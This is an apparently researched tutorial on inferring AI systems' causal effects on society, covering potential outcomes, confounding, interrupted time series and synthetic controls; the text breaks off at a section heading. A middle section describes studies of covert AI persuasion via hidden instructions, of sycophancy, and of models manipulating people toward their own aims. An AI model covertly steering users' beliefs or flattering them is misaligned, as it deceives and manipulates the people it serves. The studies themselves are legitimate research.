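# Inferring an AI system's causal influence on society from observational records

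## What does it mean to say that an AI system changed society?

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, had a billion weekly users by 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*). Over the same years, people changed how they speak, what they believe, whom they hire and how they spend their evenings. Some of that change has nothing to do with AI. Working out how much of it AI caused is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with "what if" questions.

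The cleanest way to answer such a question is a randomised experiment, in which researchers give the AI to people chosen at random, withhold it from the rest, and compare the two groups. Nobody did that when ChatGPT came out. People started using it when they liked and for their own reasons. Researchers are left with observational records, which are data on what happened without random assignment, such as podcast archives, job advertisements, opinion surveys and website logs.

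### Potential outcomes

The word "changed" implies a comparison. Statisticians express this comparison in a notation that *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) traces to studies of randomised experiments in the 1920s. A unit, i, might be a person, a firm, a region, an occupation or a word. The treatment is the event or exposure whose effect is in question. Yᵢ(1) is the unit's outcome with the treatment, and Yᵢ(0) is its outcome without it. The causal effect on that unit is the difference, Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

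An office worker uses a chatbot every day and scores 6 on a ten-point loneliness scale, a score we call Y(1). Y(0) is the score she would have had on the same day in a life without the chatbot. If Y(0) is 4, the chatbot made her lonelier, if it is 6, the chatbot had no effect, and if it is 8, the chatbot helped. No amount of data about her can show which is true, because she lives the day only once. The outcome she did not have is the counterfactual, and the statistician Paul Holland called its absence "the fundamental problem of causal inference". *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three frameworks for the subject, treats it as a missing-data problem, because every unit is missing at least one potential outcome.

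Researchers cannot observe both halves of the comparison for any one person, so they use other people to stand in for the missing half. This lets them estimate an average effect over many units, but not the effect on each individual. Cinelli and colleagues point out that if a treatment helps half of the people and harms the other half equally, the average effect is zero. A chatbot that affected people this way would appear to have made no difference.

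### How a confounder makes an effect out of nothing

Other people are good stand-ins only if they resemble the people they stand in for. Imagine a survey of 1,000 people in which chatbot use has no effect on anyone's loneliness, but living alone does, and people who live alone use chatbots more.

| Group | People | Lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Live alone, use a chatbot | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| Live alone, do not | 100 | 40 (40%) |
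| Live with others, use a chatbot | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Live with others, do not | 400 | 40 (10%) |

Across all rows of the table, 170 of the 500 chatbot users (34%) and 80 of the 500 non-users (16%) are lonely. Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, an apparent effect of 18 percentage points, even though the true effect is zero for every person in the table.

Living alone is a confounder here, something that affects both exposure to the AI and the outcome. In the notation, with E for an average, the comparison splits into two parts:

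E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

The left side, which the researcher can compute, is 18 points. The first term on the right is the causal effect on users, which is zero. The bracketed term is the difference that would have existed between the groups anyway, and it accounts for all 18 points.

In this case, comparing people who live alone only with each other removes the gap, but this is possible only because the survey recorded who lives alone. If shyness also makes people more likely to use chatbots and the survey didn't measure it, the bracket stays above zero and we can't tell from the data. Cinelli and colleagues list unjustified confidence that every relevant confounder has been measured as one of the field's recurrent failures. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang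 and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem about real chatbot users, whose social lives may have differed from other people's before they opened the app.

Confounders can also be events. ChatGPT was released while American interest rates were rising steeply, and higher rates are themselves a reason for employers to hire fewer people. A fall in hiring after November 2022 could be due to ChatGPT, higher interest rates, or both.

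### Compared with what?

Y(0) still needs a precise definition. "Without the chatbot" could mean that one person stops using it while everyone else continues, that it never existed, that people had a different company's chatbot instead, or that they had the same chatbot but it behaved differently. Each counterfactual defines a different effect, and people often switch between them when arguing about AI in public.

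Zhao and colleagues studied how using AI assistants affects the user. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, with software that blocked more than thirty of them. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a common measure of how much people differ) and saw more people in person. This is good evidence about what a break does for someone whose friends and colleagues still have their assistants, but much weaker evidence about how lonely Americans would be if ChatGPT had never been released. In about 8% of the written answers, participants described turning to other people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from an AI. In a world with no chatbots, those other people would have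 received such requests from everybody, and it is hard to guess whether that would lead to more company or more irritation.

The availability of an AI can change a population, including people who have never used it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", in 737,083 hours of podcast conversation screened for unscripted speech. The words became abruptly more common after ChatGPT's release. A podcast guest can pick up "delve" from a host without ever opening ChatGPT, and this is still part of ChatGPT's effect on spoken English. The same researchers ran an experiment with 496 people in which a brief chat led participants to adopt the chatbot's words. The experiment tests the effect of using a chatbot but leaves out this spread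 between people, while the podcast analysis covers the overall effect of availability but doesn't isolate the effect of use.

Another question is whether one model's particular traits matter, given that people will use some model. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares six language models across 12 discussion topics. Conversations with the models shifted people's beliefs by similar amounts, with no significant overall difference between models, although participants rated the conversations quite differently. AI as such could still have a large effect, because if all six models push opinion the same way, the difference between them will be roughly zero.

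The effect of using an AI system and the effect of one of its traits can even have opposite signs. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to divide money or forecast the stock market, and asked which way they were leaning. Some participants then decided alone. Others first consulted an ordinary AI that was measurably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and favoured arguments for whatever they were already inclined to choose. A third group consulted a version made more sycophantic. Talking to the ordinary AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Increasing the sycophancy weakened this effect, leaving people further apart than the ordinary AI did. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would widen the gap.

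The distinction also matters when interpreting a small effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot. Some of the chatbots were instructed to argue subtly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations relative to those of people with the unmodified chatbot. A single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36. Because everyone in the study had a chatbot throughout, the 0.034 measures only the effect of the hidden instruction. Any effect of two months of ordinary chatbot use on political opinion would be present in both groups and cancel out of the comparison.

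### Society as a complex system

Giving each person just two potential outcomes assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. Without this assumption, each person has a potential outcome for every possible pattern of who uses the AI. There are 2ⁿ patterns for n people, or more than a million for an office of twenty. To make the problem manageable, researchers assume that other people's use matters only through some summary, such as the share of a person's friends who use the AI, but they may choose the wrong summary.

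A spillover is an effect that spreads from one person to another, and it can make up most of the total effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a Facebook experiment in which users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The feature produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through those users' friends. A study that measured only the direct effect would have captured less than a fifth of the total.

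Spillovers cause a second problem when they reach the units that a researcher is using as unaffected comparisons. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an experiment that switches someone's feed from algorithmic to chronological order. That person's friends still see algorithmic feeds and reshare posts from them, so the person still sees posts the algorithm selected. Treated and untreated people end up more alike than they should be, and the estimated effect shrinks toward zero. Chatbots fit this example less closely because the conversations are private, but the emails, lesson plans and podcast talk that come out of them still reach other people.

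Feedback is a further complication, because a system's predictions or recommendations can change the behaviour they are about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this performativity and describes a recommender that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently and so makes a click more likely. Traffic forecasts have the opposite effect, because drivers fill a road once it is forecast to be clear. Language models have a slower feedback loop, in which people absorb a model's vocabulary and then write and say things on which companies may train the next model. After a few rounds, the AI's effect on language is difficult to separate from language's effect on the AI.

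Effects can also arrive late. Someone who gives up smoking for two weeks mostly becomes irritable and gains weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look beneficial, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues note. The loneliness experiment may also show a delayed effect. Zhao and colleagues found no difference in participants' feelings of competence and autonomy when the break ended, but they did find a difference two weeks later.

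An AI system's effect can also appear suddenly, once its use passes a threshold. Suppose a school tolerates chatbots until a third of its pupils are using them for essays, then abolishes homework essays. A researcher would see hardly any change in how the school teaches until that point, and then a sudden change for all pupils, including those who never used a chatbot.

A change can also persist after its cause is removed, a property called hysteresis. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine taking a language-learning app away from its long-time users for a week and finding them still fluent. It would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Inferring the effect of having AI from the effect of losing it requires the same caution.

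The most basic difficulty, which underlies all of these, is that there is only one society of the relevant kind, and no second one in which ChatGPT failed to appear. Researchers therefore can't fill in the missing outcomes by averaging, as they can when they study many people. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, add that the processes AI has entered were already complicated, and that most of them were too poorly understood beforehand for anyone to notice an early change. This lack of a baseline is a more ordinary problem than the lack of a counterfactual, but it prevents just as many studies.

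### Accident, instruction and the system's own aims

Establishing that an AI system changed an outcome does not explain how the influence came about. Some influence is incidental. For example, it seems unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wanted podcast hosts to say "delve".

Other influence results from what a developer or operator chooses to do. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate the fear that companies could steer the beliefs of millions of users. Their own hidden instruction was a deliberate, subtler version of the same thing.

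The remaining possibility is that a system influences people in pursuit of its own aims. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish a system's incentive to influence people from its intent to do so. A system has an incentive if influencing people would raise its reward in training. For example, a recommender rewarded for watch time has an incentive to draw people into a long video series that they will feel obliged to finish, though it may lack the data or the ability to act on that incentive. A system has intent if its behaviour can be explained as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. They make no claim about consciousness, and they do not absolve the designers of responsibility.

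Suppose support for a basic income rises two points among the users of one chatbot. The model may have learned a slant from its training text. The company may have written the slant into the model's instructions; Velez and colleagues chose this policy partly because AI developers have an evident interest in it. Or the model may be pursuing a goal. The effect, Y(1) − Y(0), is two points in every case. Timing occasionally helps, since a jump on the day the company rewrote the instructions is evidence for the second explanation. But most of the evidence that would distinguish the explanations is inside the company or the model: the instructions, the training set-up, and tests of whether the system adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence when circumstances change. Carroll and colleagues say that even with full access, there is no agreed way to establish intent.

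The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research moving away from misleading content broadcast at scale and toward subtler forms of manipulation, such as sycophancy and emotional exploitation. The difficulty has grown with this shift, because a flattered user would have trouble telling whether sycophancy is a by-product of training on users' approval, a commercial decision or a strategy.

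### The designs in brief

When researchers cannot run an experiment, they look for a natural experiment, which in the strict sense is an event outside their control that exposes some units and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) use the term more broadly, for any outside event that divides a population by exposure, because "as good as random" is hard to define and most useful cases only approximate it. In one of their examples, Scotland introduced a minimum price for alcohol in 2018 and England did not, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol deaths between the two countries.

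Every design in the table substitutes something observable for the missing Y(0). The assumption in the last column justifies the substitution, but no data can fully confirm that assumption.

| Design | What it compares | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | An outcome after a known date with the continuation of its earlier trend | Nothing else bent the trend at that date |
| Synthetic control | The treated unit with a weighted average of unaffected units that matched it beforehand | The match would have lasted without the treatment, and the AI did not reach the comparison units |
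| Difference-in-differences | The change in a treated group with the change in a comparison group | Parallel trends: both groups would have changed equally without the treatment |
| Staggered rollout | Units that got the AI early with units that got it later | The order of arrival is unrelated to where outcomes were already heading |
| Ban or outage | Outcomes with access and after losing it | Losing the AI undoes what having it did, and few people find a way round |
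| Comparison by exposure | Heavily exposed occupations, regions or words with lightly exposed ones | The two would otherwise have moved alike, and the exposure measure tracks real use |

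## Can a break in a trend show that an AI system had an effect?

An interrupted time series needs only one series of measurements and the date the AI system was released. The researcher extends the trend from before that date and takes the gap between it and the later measurements as the effect. This suits a system like ChatGPT, which became available almost everywhere at once and left few people without access to serve as a comparison.

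The design is common in public health. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, teach it using Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. In 59 months of hospital records, admissions for acute heart problems were 11% below the expected level after the ban began. The ban suits the design unusually well because it began everywhere on one day and because earlier research suggested that the acute risk from smoke fades quickly, so any effect should have appeared at once. An AI release usually has a clear date too, but its effects usually take longer to appear.

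### Fitting the two lines

The standard version is segmented regression, which fits one straight line before the treatment and another after it:

Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + b3·(t − T0)·D_t + e_t

In this equation, t is the number of weeks since the records began, T0 is the week of the treatment, D_t is 0 before T0 and 1 from then on, and e_t is the part of the outcome that the lines don't fit. In an imaginary example, the records come from a website where programmers ask each other for help, and a chatbot is released in week 100.

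| Coefficient | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Level at the start of the records | 1,000 questions a week |
| b1 | Weekly change before the release | +5 |
| b2 | Sudden jump or drop at the release | −120 |
| b3 | Change in the slope after the release | −8 |

The counterfactual for week 110 is 1,000 + 5 × 110, or 1,550 questions. The fitted value is 1,550 − 120 − 8 × 10, or 1,350, so the estimated effect is a loss of 200 questions that week. By week 200 the estimated loss is 920 questions a week, but this assumes that weekly questions would otherwise have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, and a straight-line projection is unreliable that far out.

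Some texts, including Lopez Bernal and colleagues' tutorial, use t instead of (t − T0) in the last term. The fitted lines are identical, but b2 then measures the gap between them at week 0. In this example, b2 would be +680, and a careless reader would mistake a sudden drop for a large rise.

A researcher can leave out b2 if only a gradual effect makes sense, or b3 if only a sudden one does. Lopez Bernal and colleagues say researchers should make that choice before looking at the results, because picking the shape that fits best makes it easier to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect.

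The design also assumes that the trends are straight lines. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, demonstrate the design on a British scheme that paid family doctors for meeting quality targets. One of their examples has only two measurements before the scheme, from 1998 and 2003. They acknowledge that nobody can check whether the earlier trend was straight, because a straight line passes through any two points.

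### Weeks that resemble their neighbours

If a site is busy this week, it will probably be busy next week, for reasons that have nothing to do with a chatbot. Statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation. Ordinary regression ignores it and treats each week as independent evidence. When neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.6 that fades steadily with distance, an average over 100 weeks is only about as precise as one over 25 independent weeks. The true margin of error is then twice what the ordinary formula gives, and a chance run of high or low weeks can easily be mistaken for a break. The usual remedy is to include the autocorrelation in the model and then check that the remaining errors look random.

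Seasons cause a related problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just before students sat exams and offices emptied for Christmas. Comparing the eight weeks before that date with the eight weeks after would show large changes in homework, hiring and web traffic in any year. Researchers adjust for seasons by estimating a separate level for each calendar month or by adding smooth yearly waves to the regression. In the Italian data, allowing for seasons and for extra scatter in the counts barely changed the estimated fall in admissions, but it widened the plausible range from about 8–14% to about 5–16%.

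### Forecasting the counterfactual

Instead of committing to a straight line, a researcher can fit a model to the earlier data only and let it forecast the rest. A Bayesian structural time series does this by treating the outcome as a sum of hidden parts:

Y_t = level_t + season_t + β·x_t + noise

The level drifts a little each week, the season repeats, and x_t is another series that moves with the outcome but that the treatment does not affect. The model uses the data before T0 to estimate which combinations of these parts are plausible, then projects thousands of them forward. Subtracting the projections from the real outcome gives a range of possible effects rather than a single number. The best-known version is CausalImpact, which Kay Brodersen and colleagues published in 2015.

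The forecast depends on the assumption that the parts keep behaving as before. In *Dynamic causal inference with time series data*, Schaffe-Odeleye, Takanashi and colleagues (2026) observe that CausalImpact often needs a good x_t to produce stable forecasts. They also show that a treatment can change how a series moves as well as its level. For example, traffic on the imaginary help site might recover from a dip within a week before people have a chatbot to turn to, but take months afterwards. Methods that test only for a new level or slope can give biased answers in such cases.

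*Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026) used simulations with one to ten years of monthly data to test whether the 95% ranges contained the true counterfactual 95% of the time. Segmented regression fell well short, because its range does not widen as the forecast moves away from the data. CausalImpact did better but dropped below 95% for series of intermediate length. Cho's own method stayed at or above 95%. It keeps every reasonably smooth curve that fits the past and widens the range as those curves spread apart. Cho modelled the simulations on the data for which the method was built, which gave it some advantage.

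### What has to be true

Cho also sets out the conditions under which the design identifies an effect, meaning that unlimited data would give the right answer. The two most important are that the treatment has no effect before it begins, and that the relationship that predicted the outcome beforehand would have continued to hold without the treatment.

The first condition is often manageable. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions*, a 2026 paper on counts such as admissions or arrests, recommends moving T0 back to when people first heard that the treatment was coming. Kontopantelis and colleagues similarly set aside the year before the doctors' scheme, because practices already knew the targets.

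Most AI studies are vulnerable on the second condition, because a factor that stayed constant throughout the earlier period, and so was not visible in the trend, may start to change after T0. Cho's main application shows how much care it takes to guard against this. In June 2008 the US Supreme Court struck down a near-total ban on handguns in Washington, D.C. Cho estimates about 90 additional background checks on buyers over the next four months, and stops the count in October because Barack Obama's election in November may have sent people to gun shops for a different reason. To test the result further, Cho looks at rifles and shotguns, which the ruling did not concern, and finds no clear change.

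Another check is a false-date test, in which the researcher repeats the analysis as if the treatment had happened earlier than it did. The test should show no effect. In the handgun data, segmented regression produced "effects" at 58% to 67% of the false dates, while Cho's method produced none. Without this test, a researcher using segmented regression on those records could have mistaken such a break for a real effect.

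Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. As Cho says, it "can only falsify". False dates show how the series behaved before T0, so the test can't rule out the influence of something new that arrived at T0 or later. For example, running the test on American hiring in 2019 would not show whether the interest-rate rises of 2022 affected hiring.

### Finding a date nobody announced

Companies change their algorithms without telling anyone, so researchers sometimes have to estimate the date of a change as well as its effect. A common tool, the CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up each observation's difference from the overall average. If an account's views are below average until July and above average afterwards, the sum falls until July and then rises, and the turning point is the estimated date of the break.

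Every series has a turning point somewhere, so a search for a break will always find a date. The researcher has to check whether the break is larger than the largest one that chance would produce in a series with no real break. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests of neighbouring dates overlap, so the real figure is smaller, but a break found by searching still needs stronger evidence than one at a date fixed in advance.

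Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic used this approach to test whether X (formerly Twitter), where a recommendation algorithm helps decide which posts people see, had begun to promote its owner, Elon Musk, before the 2024 US presidential election. Iyer (2024) describes their procedure in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*. They applied a CUSUM to engagement with Musk's posts between January and October 2024 and found a break at about 13 July. They then used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the change in Musk's engagement with the change for other prominent political accounts.

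The table below shows large rises in views, retweets and likes, taken from the researchers' own summary, *Tech billionaire Elon Musk's social media posts have had a 'sudden boost'* (Andrejevic and Graham, 2024). The per-view rows and the last column are calculated from those rises by division.

| After the break | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
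| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |
| Retweets per view | +42% | +61% | −12% |
| Likes per view | +20% | +46% | −18% |

Much of the growth in Musk's views was therefore shared by the other accounts. The difference-in-differences estimate, an average of 6.4 million extra views, makes the growth specific to Musk look larger because it subtracts raw counts. The published figures are consistent with each other if Musk averaged roughly 4.8 million views before the break and the others about 0.35 million. An identical 57% rise for everyone would then have given Musk 2.5 million more extra views than the others, without any favouritism.

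### The other thing that happened on 13 July

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and shortly afterwards Musk endorsed Trump on X. Either event could have led millions of people to look at Musk's posts without any change to the algorithm. Over the following months Musk was one of the campaign's main donors and most vocal supporters, so his posts changed as well as his audience. Andrejevic and Graham mention the assassination attempt in their article, but the working paper does not. The technology blog Pixel Envy calls this omission "a conspicuous absence".

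Comparison accounts can control for a general surge of interest in politics, but not for a surge of interest in Musk. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) gives the general rule that a comparison series must reflect whatever else happened at that moment while remaining unaffected by the treatment. No other account in the study belonged to a platform owner who had just endorsed a candidate. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) suggests adding a second comparison group when one may not be enough, but that doesn't help if both groups fail to reflect the same outside event.

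The explanations are easier to tell apart in an earlier episode. In *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024) studied February 2023, when Musk openly discussed changes to the platform's algorithm. Views of Musk's posts jumped between 13 and 16 February, while views of President Joe Biden's did not. Likes and other responses to Musk's posts also rose, but the chance that a view led to a like stayed the same, which suggests that more people were seeing the posts rather than that viewers liked them more.

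In July 2024, by contrast, responses per view rose for Musk and rose even more for the comparison accounts. Showing posts to more people would not make each viewer more likely to retweet them, so greater public interest probably explains a good part of the rise. Musk's smaller increase could have occurred because X also pushed his posts to people who cared less about them, but it is equally consistent with the news drawing in curious people who viewed the posts without responding.

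A third possibility is that an algorithm that promotes whatever people respond to amplified a surge of interest without anyone at X changing the code. Researchers can detect such amplification by comparing what the algorithm shows a user with what a chronological feed would have shown the same user. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) made that comparison in early 2023 and found that Musk's account gained more from the algorithm than any other, by a wide margin. Repeating the comparison just before and after 13 July would have been far more informative than the break in views. Researchers would still have needed X's code or logs to distinguish a special boost for Musk from ordinary ranking by popularity. According to Pixel Envy, X had not updated its published code since July 2023.

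Andrejevic and Graham also compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts. The break in this comparison fell on 14 July, and the Republican accounts gained about 950,000 additional views, with no significant partisan difference in retweets. An attempt on the life of the Republican candidate would interest Republican audiences even if the algorithm had not changed. The groups were also poorly matched, since the Democrats were all politicians and the Republicans were commentators and Trump's son. The study is good evidence that something changed on X in mid-July, but it gives little reason to think that the algorithm changed.

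### Three percentage points

When a change in a trend is small, even a minor event can cast doubt on its cause. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) used language models to read the acknowledgments of 11,718 working papers dated from 2018 to October 2026. The papers came from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), through which many American economists circulate their research before journals publish it. The share of papers that thanked a human research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% afterwards.

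With that many papers, chance variation in which ones appeared is unlikely to explain the whole three-point fall. The problem is the 40% baseline. Credits to assistants peaked in 2021 and 2022, perhaps because economists hired more help during the pandemic, and a return to normal would look exactly like a fall caused by ChatGPT. When Wallsten uses only 2018 and 2019 as the baseline, the fall shrinks to about two and a half points, with a p-value of 0.04 (the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed). Authors sometimes add thanks in later versions of a paper, and correcting for this leaves a fall of about two points and a p-value of 0.08. Two reasonable decisions about the data therefore change the result from clearly significant to not significant at the usual 5% level.

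A false-date test supports the same conclusion. Credits peaked in 2021 and 2022, so a test that pretended the treatment began at the start of 2021 would have found a rise, two years before economists had a useful chatbot. Since credits could rise without a useful chatbot, they could easily have fallen again without one.

Some of Wallsten's other results are sturdier. Authors who published in both periods thank assistants three to five points less often than before, whichever baseline Wallsten uses, so a change in who writes NBER papers can't be the whole story. But if AI were replacing assistants, one would expect the fall to be steepest where economists say they use AI, and for the most part it isn't. Credits in asset pricing fell by 10 points in 2025 and 2026 compared with earlier years, yet none of that field's papers in 2026 mentioned using AI. (Authors may of course use it and keep quiet.)

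The exception is NBER's series on statistical methods. In 2026 only 2 of its 28 papers thanked an assistant, and in 8 the authors said they had used AI. The low number of thanks is the study's most striking result but one of its least secure, because Wallsten noticed it after looking through every field. Searching fields for a large fall carries the same risk as searching dates for a large break. The same authors still thanked assistants in 39% of their 18 papers outside the series that year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had stopped hiring them.

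Nor is a line in the acknowledgments the same thing as a job. Economists may have changed their minds about whom to thank.

### When there is no clear date

Wallsten's series might show so little because the effect has barely begun. Papers come out long after the work is done, and economists need time to learn how to instruct and check a model before they can do without an assistant. Tools that could run code on a user's data existed by mid-2023, but tools that could carry out a long task with little supervision arrived only in 2025. If the 2025 tools are the ones that replace assistants, looking for a break in November 2022 would miss their effect.

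Studies of employment have the same difficulty. *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (Oh Lam, 2026) describes research that found little sign of falling demand for workers in AI-exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, and notes that late 2022 may be too early a date because the first models were much weaker than later ones. Vocabulary can change faster than employment because people can adopt a new word without reorganising their work, which helps to explain why the podcast study could find an abrupt change.

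Suppose AI eventually lowers the share of papers thanking an assistant by ten points, spread evenly over five years. The effect grows by two points a year, with no jump at any date. In the segmented regression, b2 is therefore zero and the whole effect appears in b3, the change in slope. A slight change in slope is much harder to detect than a jump, and it can have many other causes, including the fading effects of a pandemic.

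Some systems also change too often for a useful before-and-after comparison. Musk has said that X's algorithm would be updated "every 24 to 48 hours", according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). A researcher estimating the effect of each update would have only a day or two of data on either side, so they could detect only a very large effect.

Collecting more years of data gives a slow effect time to grow, but it also gives recessions, elections and newer AI models time to change the trend. Cho considers short periods after the treatment more credible for this reason, although a short period will show little of an effect that takes five years to appear.

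## Can a weighted mix of unaffected cases show what would have happened without the AI?

If a recession begins after an AI is released, places that went through the same recession without the AI can show the recession's effect on an outcome, which the outcome's earlier trend can't. These places must be similar enough to the place that had the AI, and the choice of places can be hard to justify. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, gives the example of economist David Card's well-known study of the 1980 Mariel boatlift, which brought a large number of Cubans to Miami. Card compared unemployment in Miami with the average of four other cities, and a sceptic could ask why he picked those four.

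The synthetic control method, which Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced in 2003, replaces this judgement with a calculation. The researcher gathers a donor pool of unaffected units and finds the weighted average of them that best matches the treated unit before the treatment. The researcher then uses that average after the treatment to estimate what would have happened to the treated unit without it.

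### Finding the weights

Call the treated unit 1 and the donors 2 to J + 1, so that J is the number of donors. At time t, the estimated outcome without the treatment is

Ŷ₁,ₜ(0) = w₂·Y₂,ₜ + w₃·Y₃,ₜ + … (one term for each donor)

The researcher picks the weights w that bring this sum as close as possible to the treated unit's outcomes before the treatment. No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to one. The weights stay the same after the treatment, and the estimated effect is the gap between the treated unit's real outcome and the weighted average.

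Suppose a company releases an AI system in one country but not in countries A and B, and the outcome is the number of new software firms per 100,000 people.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated country | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Donor A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Donor B | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Synthetic control (2/3 A + 1/3 B) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

If A has weight w, then B has weight 1 − w, and matching year 1 requires 8w + 14(1 − w) = 10, so w = 2/3. The same weights match years 2 and 3 exactly, which almost never happens with real data. After the release, the synthetic control is at 16 and the treated country is at 18, so the estimated effect is 2.

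Extending the treated country's own trend would also have given 16. The two methods give different answers when something affects every country. If a recession had left A at 12 and B at 18, the synthetic control would have been at 14 and the estimated effect would have been 4, while the old trend would still have given 16.

The restrictions on the weights prevent extrapolation. If the treated country had been at 20, 22 and 24, no average of A and B could have reached it, and the researcher would have seen from the poor fit that the donors were unsuitable. Weights of −1 on A and 2 on B would match it perfectly, but the combination would describe a country unlike either A or B. Abadie points out that ordinary regression can extrapolate in this way without the researcher noticing. The restrictions also tend to make most weights zero, so readers can see which few donors make up the comparison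 and argue about them.

### Why a good fit is not enough

The method's standard test case is California, which raised its cigarette tax after a 1988 vote. *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error* (Ferguson and Ross, 2021) applied the method to Virginia, which had no such programme, so the correct estimate was zero. The synthetic Virginia, a weighted mix of other states, closely matched actual cigarette sales before 1989 but predicted sales in 2000 badly. Another mix predicted 2000 exactly, but a researcher in 1989 would have had no reason to choose it, because it fitted the early years slightly worse.

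Over-fitting can produce a mix that fits the earlier data well but forecasts badly. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) treats it as a central source of bias in these studies. With many donors and few earlier measurements, some mix will match the treated unit's random ups and downs, which don't help predict its future.

The estimate is also biased if the AI affected a donor. Suppose people in country A reached the AI through foreign accounts, and this raised A's outcome by 1.5. Without the AI, A would have been at 12.5 and the synthetic control at 15, so the true effect is 3, not the estimated 2. The error is the donor's weight times the spillover, 2/3 × 1.5 = 1. If the AI had instead lowered A's outcome by 1.5, perhaps because founders moved to the country that had it, the true effect would be 1 and the estimate of 2 would be double that. The fit before the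 release is perfect in every case, so checking it can't reveal the error.

Statisticians have proposed ways to handle donors that the treatment may have affected. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, estimate the spillovers together with the main effect, and find evidence of spillovers from California's tobacco programme to other states. Their method depends on the researcher describing the pattern of spillovers correctly, though they offer a test of that description. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) describes a procedure that forecasts each donor's outcomes from the donors' earlier data and drops donors that depart from the forecast. The procedure assumes that past patterns continue, so a recession could make an unaffected donor look affected.

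### Placebo tests across donors

With only one treated unit, researchers can't directly measure how large a gap could arise by chance. They usually run a placebo test across units, in which they pretend that each donor in turn was the treated one, build a synthetic control for it from the others, and measure its gap. A common measure is the average squared gap after the treatment date divided by the average squared gap before it, which keeps a donor whose synthetic control never fitted well from appearing to show a large effect.

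The p-value is the share of all J + 1 units, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's. If the treatment did nothing and every unit was equally likely to receive it, the treated unit would still have the largest ratio with probability 1/(J + 1). Because the treated unit is always counted, the p-value can't go below 1/(J + 1), however large the effect. With the two donors in the worked example, the minimum is 1/3.

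This limit affects real studies. Lei and Sudijono (2025), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, note that Abadie and Gardeazabal's original study, on the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, had 17 regions. Its lowest possible p-value was 1/17, or 0.059, so it could not pass the usual 5% threshold. In another study, California ranked first among 39 states, which gives a p-value of 0.026. Had it ranked second, the p-value would have been 0.051. Lei and Sudijono's test leaves out two units at a time, which produces many more comparisons and lets the p-value vary in much finer steps.

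The assumption that every unit was equally likely to receive the treatment is also doubtful, since states with different politics pass different taxes. For California, Lei and Sudijono calculate that the result stays significant as long as no state's chance of treatment differed from an equal share by more than a factor of about 1.4.

### Synthetic difference-in-differences

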